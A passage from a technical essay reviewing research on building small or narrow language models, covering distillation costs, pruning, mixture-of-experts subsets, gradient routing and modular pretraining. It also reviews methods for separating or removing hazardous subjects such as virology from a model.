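| Running the teacher on the student's data | $1.6\times10^{21}$ |
| Training the teacher | $48\times10^{21}$ |

Training the student accounts for about 1% of the total cost. Even if the teacher is free, running it costs more than training the student. For the same money, ordinary training could use about 370 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

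Busbridge and colleagues find that if the developer has to train a teacher for one student, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same total computation. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and when the student's budget is not too large. Given enough data and computation, ordinary training catches up, though this takes longer for larger students.

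These results concern general models, because the teacher and student learned from the same kind of web text. They do not show what happens when the student trains only on a narrow target. In that case, ordinary training might never produce the skill, however long it runs.

Distillation may not solve that problem either. A teacher that has mastered a composite parity task gives almost all the probability to the correct label, which is already in the training data. A student trained only on composite examples would therefore learn almost nothing extra from the teacher, and would probably fail as the networks in the earlier experiment did. Pruning might succeed because the pruned network keeps some of the neurons that compute the atomic parities. A teacher can pass on the prerequisites if it writes out its intermediate steps, or if the student also trains on the atomic tasks.

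### Small models that reason well and know little

Developers of small mathematics models now rely heavily on written step-by-step solutions. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that VibeThinker-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters, competes with much larger models on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on programming. It scored 20 to 40 points below the leading models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a larger successor that is also strong on contest mathematics and code but weaker on GPQA.

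Both papers suggest that a small network can hold good methods of reasoning but lacks room for broad knowledge. This is plausible and fits Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core. But the larger models also had broader training, so the gap between them and the small models could come partly from the data. Training a model of the same small size on more science data would separate the two explanations.

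VibeThinker's 1.5-billion-parameter model began as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba made by continuing to train a general Qwen2.5 model, so the VibeThinker models are not evidence that a reasoning model can do without broad pretraining. The contest-programming models that Ficek and colleagues trained on other models' solutions also started as general models.

*Limite 1B* (2026) comes much closer to a real test. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model from random weights on 237 billion tokens chosen for mathematics. About 46% of the data was problems with solutions, and 19% was artificial textbooks, lecture notes and lessons. The remaining 35% was filtered web text, mostly related to science and mathematics, included so that the model could understand problems worded in different ways.

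They then trained it on millions of written solutions, followed by more targeted examples and reinforcement learning. The finished model scored 94% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. The models that matched it used 10 to 1,000 times as much training computation.

This is good evidence that a network can perform a difficult narrow skill without broad pretraining of its own. Before training on the solutions and reinforcement learning, the model solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems, but only 3% of the AIME problems when it answered without extended reasoning. The later stages therefore made a very large difference, although the test conditions were not identical.

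Other models still produced much of the student's training data. They wrote the artificial textbooks and rewrote about 40% of the web pages, and Prignano and colleagues used language models to check samples from every source. If those models were general, the student got some of the benefits of breadth indirectly, through their clear explanations and worked steps. By the rough rule above, pretraining the student accounts for about $1.4\times10^{21}$ of the estimated $1.7\times10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate can include little of the computation used to produce that material.

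The model is also narrow in practice. Prignano and colleagues say that outside mathematics it may misunderstand a request or answer a loosely related mathematical question instead. Even within mathematics, it can struggle with knowledge of the literature and with formal proofs. Their main tests are all mathematical, so they give examples of its weakness outside mathematics but don't measure the extent.

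### Small, narrow, or both

The next table compares the methods on the measurements that matter for a specialist model. The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Work and method | Data after the general model, if any | Final size | Performance on the target | Ability outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues, pruning and recovery | Less Python than distillation or training from scratch | 1 billion parameters, minus half the MLP neurons and a fifth of the residual stream | Same Python loss as the original | Not measured |
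| Michaud and colleagues, distillation into a new network | More Python than pruning for the same loss | Several sizes | Worse than pruning with equal data | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues, pruning alone | Sample documents, no training | 8 billion, minus 45% | 85% of the original score | 77% of the original MMLU score |
| Tian and colleagues, scoring weights | 256 examples, no training | 32 billion, half of them set to zero | 94% of the original score | Slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text |
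| Siam and colleagues, pruning and fine-tuning | About 7,500 mathematics problems | 7 billion, minus 35% of the MLP neurons | 74% of problems solved, down from 94% | Answers changed, correctness not measured |
| Prignano and colleagues, narrow training and distillation | 237 billion tokens and millions of solutions, with no general model to start from | 1 billion | 94% on AIME 2026 | Weak, by its developers' account |

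A pruned model starts with all the general model's abilities, and of these pruning methods, only group lasso reliably removed the unwanted ones, in a small parity network. A student that starts from random weights has only the abilities it gets from its data and teacher. Pruning is more practical for someone who wants a cheap model and can download a good general one. If the goal is a model without dangerous knowledge, training a new student on carefully chosen material looks more promising, though the teacher's solutions could also carry unwanted knowledge.

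None of these experiments measured how far a network can shrink as its task gets narrower. That would be a better test of whether a general model is a collection of separate skills. Michaud and colleagues pruned a language model only for Python files as a whole, and Zhao and colleagues removed a fixed share of the parameters regardless of the user's request.

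## Training a broad network so that its parts can be used alone

Pruning an ordinary network is a poor way to isolate a skill, so a developer can instead train a general model whose parts still work when the rest is removed. Mixture-of-experts models look like a good starting point because they are already divided into parts.

### Experts that specialise in kinds of word

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's usual MLP block with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router. For a token with activations $x$, the router gives every expert $i$ a probability $p_i(x)$. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs:

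$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Many designs also include a shared expert that runs on every token. Running only a few experts saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need any of the others.

Keeping only the experts that a subject such as mathematics uses most made a standard model much less accurate in tests by Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), reported in *EMO*. The model had 128 experts in each layer, with 8 active for each token. For each subject in MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, they ranked the experts by average probability on sample questions and kept the top ones. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 15. The full model scored only 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, so a 15-point loss there would leave it barely better than guessing. A more elaborate selection method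 helped when many experts remained, but accuracy still fell sharply as the subsets got smaller.

When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the groups from the standard model were kinds of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. This specialisation doesn't suit using a few experts alone, because any page of mathematics contains all of these kinds of word and so needs experts from all over the model.

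The model may still store subjects in separate places at a finer scale. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that neurons specialised in one subject or another concentrate in a few experts, but that the same neurons often serve several subjects, so the boundaries between experts don't match the boundaries between subjects.

### One pool of experts for each document

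EMO, the model that Wang and colleagues designed, has the same architecture as the standard one but a different training rule. Most documents stay on one subject, so EMO makes all the tokens in a document choose from the same limited pool of experts. To find the pool for a document of $T$ tokens, the router averages its probabilities over the whole document and takes the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

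$$\mathcal{P}=\text{top }d\text{ experts by }\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_i(x_t)$$

It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\hat p_i(x_t)=\frac{p_i(x_t)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{P}}p_j(x_t)}\quad\text{for } i\in\mathcal{P}$$

In this made-up example, a document has three tokens, the layer has four experts, the pool holds two of them, and each token uses one.

| Token | A | B | C | D | Standard choice | Choice within the pool |
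|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| integral | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A | A |
| of | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | D | C |
| sine | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A | A |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.20 | | |

The pool is A and C. In a standard model, "of" would go to D, which might handle prepositions from every subject. Here it has to go to C, so C learns to handle "of" in mathematical text. The model receives document boundaries but no subject labels.

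The rule conflicts with another part of training. Developers normally add a penalty that stops the router from sending everything to a few favourite experts:

$$n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i\,P_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and one expert per token, the penalty is 1 if the router uses them equally and 4 if it always uses the same one. Training programs usually calculate the penalty over a few documents at a time, which pushes the router to spread each document's tokens across many experts. Wang and colleagues counted expert use across a much larger set of documents. The router could then use an expert only for mathematics, as long as it used all the experts about equally across the whole set.

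The pool size used in training also mattered. In a smaller trial, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU when it used 32 experts and 33.6% when it used all 128. When Wang and colleagues instead drew a new pool size at random for every document, the model scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

### A slice of a general model

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. Wang and colleagues trained it and a standard model on the same trillion tokens of broad text, then on another 50 billion. Using all their experts, the two models scored as follows.

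| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO matches the standard model on MMLU but scores almost 2 points lower on written answers and on arithmetic, though Wang and colleagues say that it matches the standard model. When both models were trained on only 130 billion tokens, EMO was again behind, by 1.8 points on written answers and 1 point on arithmetic. Training for separable subjects therefore seems to reduce general ability slightly.

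The benefit appears when most of the experts have been removed. The next table shows EMO's scores without retraining. The sizes are estimates from the rounded parameter counts. The last column shows a model trained normally on the first trillion tokens and with document pools only for the last 50 billion.

| Experts kept | Approximate size | EMO, MMLU | EMO, GSM8K | Pools used late, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
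| 128 | 14 billion | 42.8 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 3.6 billion | 41.4 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 1.9 billion | 39.9 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 1 billion | 36.1 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

EMO loses about 1 point when it keeps a quarter of its experts and about 3 points when it keeps an eighth. The 3-point loss is about a sixth of the model's margin over guessing, which is still small given that most of the model has been removed. Choosing the experts for a subject took only a handful of sample questions. Introducing pools late in training gave the model some of the same ability to work in parts, so a developer might not have to start again from random weights.

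EMO's groups of tokens also seemed to correspond to subjects, including health, US politics, and film and music reviews. In both models, the early layers processed different subjects similarly, and only the later layers clearly separated them.

### What the slice still contains

A mathematics subset of EMO keeps the attention layers and the shared expert along with the mathematical experts. The attention layers and shared expert learned from all the text, so anything they learned about cookery or Rome remains when other experts are removed.

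Wang and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch to compare with the subsets, one the size of a 32-expert subset and the other the size of an 8-expert subset. They trained these models and EMO on 130 billion tokens each. EMO's subsets matched or beat the small models on particular subjects but did worse on questions in MMLU's "other" category, as one would expect if the subsets had specialised.

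But the small models were trained on the same broad text as EMO, so the comparison shows only that a subset of a large general model can beat a small general model on one subject, not that it would beat a small model trained mostly on that subject. Wang and colleagues also tested each subset only on its own subject, so it is unclear how much ability the subsets keep on other subjects.

### Choosing where each example is learned

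EMO leaves the model to work out its own divisions. A developer who knows in advance which subject to separate can choose the parameters that will learn it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a general method for this. Training works out how to change each parameter by passing gradients backwards through the network. Their method multiplies the gradient along each connection by a weight $\alpha$, which the developer can set differently for each example $x$:

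$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u\alpha_{vu}(x)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $v$ is a value inside the network, and the sum runs over the values $u$ that the network calculates directly from $v$. The tildes mark the altered gradients. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting some to 0 stops an example from changing earlier parts of the network through those connections, although the network still uses all its parts to make the prediction.

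Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild the pictures. They used pictures of 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and pictures of 5 to 9 to train only the last 16, and they penalized large values. A second network given only the last 16 numbers could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same blur for every picture of 0 to 4.

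Narrowing the training data did not produce the same result. When Cloud and colleagues trained the compressing network on only half the digits, its 32 numbers still held enough information to rebuild the other half accurately. All digits share strokes and curves, so the network had learned a more general skill. A developer who needs a model to be bad at something can't assume that leaving it out of the training data will be enough.

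Another experiment showed that routing a few examples can concentrate related knowledge in the same part of a network. Cloud and colleagues sent the gradients for the word "California" through one dimension of the residual stream in a 303-million-parameter language model. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this *absorption*. Once part of the network is good at predicting one kind of text, it also helps predict similar text, so there is less error left to train the rest of the network to do the same.

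The method separated knowledge less cleanly in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words connected with virology to a set of neurons in the first eight layers and then deleted those neurons. The loss on text about biological threats rose by 1.69, but the loss on ordinary educational text rose by 1.94, so the neurons had evidently been important for general text too. After a short period of further training, which included two documents about biological threats, the increases were 0.18 on the text about biological threats and 0.03 on the educational text. The model had therefore lost more virology than general knowledge, but this became clear only after the further training.

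### Separating biology from the rest of Wikipedia

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve some neurons and attention heads for the subject they want to remove, and treat training examples in three ways.

| Example | Reserved parameters during prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | On | Reserved only |
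| Labelled as something else | Off | All others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The second rule trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, which should prevent the kind of general damage that Cloud and colleagues saw.

They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. They compared the method with filtering out biology articles, and with a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

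After its reserved parameters were deleted, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects, its loss was between those of the two filtered models. It had therefore kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed, while learning less biology from those articles than the model with the weaker filter. A medical article may include a passage on how cells divide. Masking lets the reserved parameters absorb that passage while the others learn the rest, but a filter on whole articles has to keep or remove both.

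Masking made training about 5% or 6% less efficient on general topics (the paper gives both figures). The models were small, and Shilov and colleagues measured only loss.

A more artificial test measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the parameters that stay. It used a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with some parameters reserved for Spanish and a fifth of the Spanish left unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the remaining parameters learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. Leakage was lower in larger models across the range tested, 8 to 64 million parameters. English and Spanish are easier to tell apart than biology and medicine, though, because they share few words.

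### A core with removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives each layer a large core block of neurons and one small module for each special subject. A layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. There is no router, because labels on the training data decide which modules run. On text about virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from that text, but the core does so only part of the time, with a probability that the developer sets. On general text the core always learns, and now and then a random module runs as well, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.

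To compare results across subjects, Roland and colleagues use a *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training goes on. They then find the step at which it had the same loss as the model they are testing, and divide by its total number of steps:

$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{\text{step at which the ordinary model had this loss}}{\text{step at which it finished}}$$

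Suppose the ordinary model reaches a loss of 2.1 at step 6,500 and finishes at step 10,000 with a loss of 2.0. Another model with a loss of 2.1 then has a ratio of 0.65. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a ratio that seems low can correspond to a small difference in loss.

In the first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model on children's stories about 48 topics and gave four of the topics their own modules. When they kept a topic's module, the topic's ratio stayed near 1. When they switched off the module for stories about a deadline or time limit, that topic's ratio fell to 0.61. A model trained without any of those stories scored 0.65.

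The second number is the better guide to what shared training supplies, because that model had never seen the topic. After training on stories about other things, it did as well on deadline stories as the ordinary model did after 65% of its training. This is unsurprising, because children's stories share most of their vocabulary and grammar whatever they are about. For medicine, the ratio for Rathi and Radford's filtered model was about one seven-thousandth by a similar measure. How much shared training supplies therefore depends heavily on how specialised the subject is and how much the test focuses on specialised words.

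Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, scientific papers and code, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM performed about as well as data filtering, which needed five training runs to produce the same five combinations of subjects. Switching on all four modules together did not worsen performance on virology. When half of the training data had no labels, the removed subjects had an average ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, presumably because of absorption.

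Finally, they trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the ratio fell on removed subjects but mostly stayed high on the general data and virology, the subject they kept. Roland and colleagues suggest that most of what a small model learns from any text is general language, which it can also learn from other subjects. A large model has already learned that, so it goes on to learn specialised material, which it can get only from text on the subject. If so, the core supplies a smaller part of a specialist's skill as models improve. However, they ran the two largest sizes only once each, and GRAM's result on virology at 5 billion parameters did not fit the pattern of the other results.

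### Moving knowledge after training

These methods all require the developer to plan ahead, but in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate hazardous knowledge in mixture-of-experts models that had already finished pretraining. They added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts used more for hazardous text than for general text. Hazardous text trained only the new experts, general text trained only the old ones, and additional losses trained the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. After deleting the new experts, they used an existing unlearning method to clean up what remained.

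Jin and colleagues tested the result on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. Without the new experts, the finished version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 80.8% to 32.4% on WMDP-Bio, but only from 80.1% to 77.2% on MMLU. They conclude that the new experts hold the hazardous knowledge.

Results for another model, Intern-S2, suggest that much of the knowledge had stayed where it was. Before the clean-up, deleting the new experts lowered that model's score from 79.4% to 64.3%. The clean-up lowered it further to 29.6%, a larger drop than the deletion caused. Moving knowledge already spread through a network is evidently harder than keeping it separate from the start. Scores in neighbouring subjects fell too. When Jin and colleagues removed biological knowledge, biology and health questions accounted for more than half of the drop in the MMLU score, although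 they make up 15% of the test.

Further training generally restores an ability more slowly if developers removed it by deleting the parameters dedicated to it than if they suppressed it in a finished network.

### Removing one subject or keeping only one

Gradient routing, selective masking, GRAM and Jin and colleagues' method all remove one subject from a general model and keep nearly all of its other knowledge. That suits a developer who wants a general assistant without virology, but building a narrow system requires keeping one subject and removing the rest.

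Keeping only the parameters reserved for a subject, and deleting the rest, won't produce a narrow network that works alone. In the Wikipedia model, the parameters reserved for biology are about 2% of the neurons and 3% of the attention heads. They learned biology while the other parameters were running, so training didn't push them to learn English grammar or anything else that the others already supplied. On their own, they would probably be useless. GRAM's modules depend on the core in the same way.

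Roland and colleagues also tested an older design, DEMix, which has a separate expert for every domain and no core. It did poorly when some domains had much less data than others, because each expert had to learn the basics of language from its own small share of the data. This is some of the most direct evidence that a specialist needs a common foundation, although it doesn't show how broad that foundation has to be.

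A developer could try to shrink the core by giving more subjects their own modules. In the story experiments, Roland and colleagues increased the number of special topics from 4 to 20, and the topics stayed fairly separate. But they kept the special topics at a fifth of the data, so the core still learned from the other four fifths. To get a narrow system this way, the modules would have to hold almost everything except common language and reasoning, and someone would have to decide what counts as common. EMO is the closest test so far because Wang and colleagues kept one subject at a time, but its common parts had still trained on everything.

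### Experts trained separately and merged

Another approach starts with a general model and adds experts to it. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a general model of 7 billion parameters and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. A frozen copy of the general model's neurons ran alongside each expert during training. The team then combined all the experts into one mixture-of-experts model and trained only a small router to choose between them.

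Earlier projects merged experts during pretraining. Branch-Train-Merge averaged their weights, Branch-Train-MiX combined them with a router and trained them further together, and FlexOlmo kept the attention layers frozen so that the experts would work together. Morrison and colleagues found that frozen attention layers hurt the later stages of training, which have to change the model's behavior as well as its knowledge, so they unfroze the shared layers in stages and averaged the resulting versions of those layers at the end.

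| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| General model at the start | 23.6 | 11.8 |
| With the mathematics expert | 55.8 | 22.1 |
| With the code expert | 26.9 | 50.4 |
| All experts merged | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| Retrained on all the data together | 55.9 | 59.6 |

Merging reduced performance very little, and mathematics and code look like fairly separate skills. Mathematical training nearly doubled the code score, but training the tool-use and safety experts also raised it, to 16.9 and 15.7, so part of that gain probably came from the general instructions that every expert trained on. Retraining one model on all the data gave the same result in mathematics and a much better one in code. However, that retraining started from an earlier stage of the general model, so the difference may not come from learning the subjects together.

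None of these specialists is small, because each contains the general model's neurons as well as its own. The method makes a skill easier to add or replace, but every skill still depends on the general model and its broad pretraining.

### Facts stored outside the core

Memory banks keep the shared part of the network small. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) trained small language models that load extra parameters depending on the topic. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters, then split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. Each cluster can have its own block of parameters. For a question about chemistry, the model might load one block for science, one for chemistry and one for the periodic table, and add their neurons to its own.

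The common part, called the anchor, is trained on every document, while each block is trained only on documents in its cluster. If the clusters were equal in size, a block at the third level would be trained on one document in 4,096. Text about other subjects can't overwrite what a block has stored, which should help the block retain rare facts.

A 160-million-parameter anchor scored 34.1% on tests that depend on specific knowledge. With 18 million additional memory parameters, fetched from a bank of 4.6 billion, it scored 40.3%, almost as high as an ordinary model with 410 million parameters (40.9%). The effect was largest for rare facts. Memories raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 17% to 83% on the atomic numbers of the elements that web text mentions least.

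This resembles Karpathy's proposal for a small core that reasons well and looks things up, except that the model fetches parameters instead of text. A company could in principle ship the anchor with only the blocks for one subject, though the product would lack many facts about other subjects. But the anchor would still have trained on the whole web, and Pouransari and colleagues designed the memories to improve knowledge, leaving work on the anchor's reasoning for later. Their results show that rare facts don't have to be stored in the core, but not how small a core could be and still write good software.
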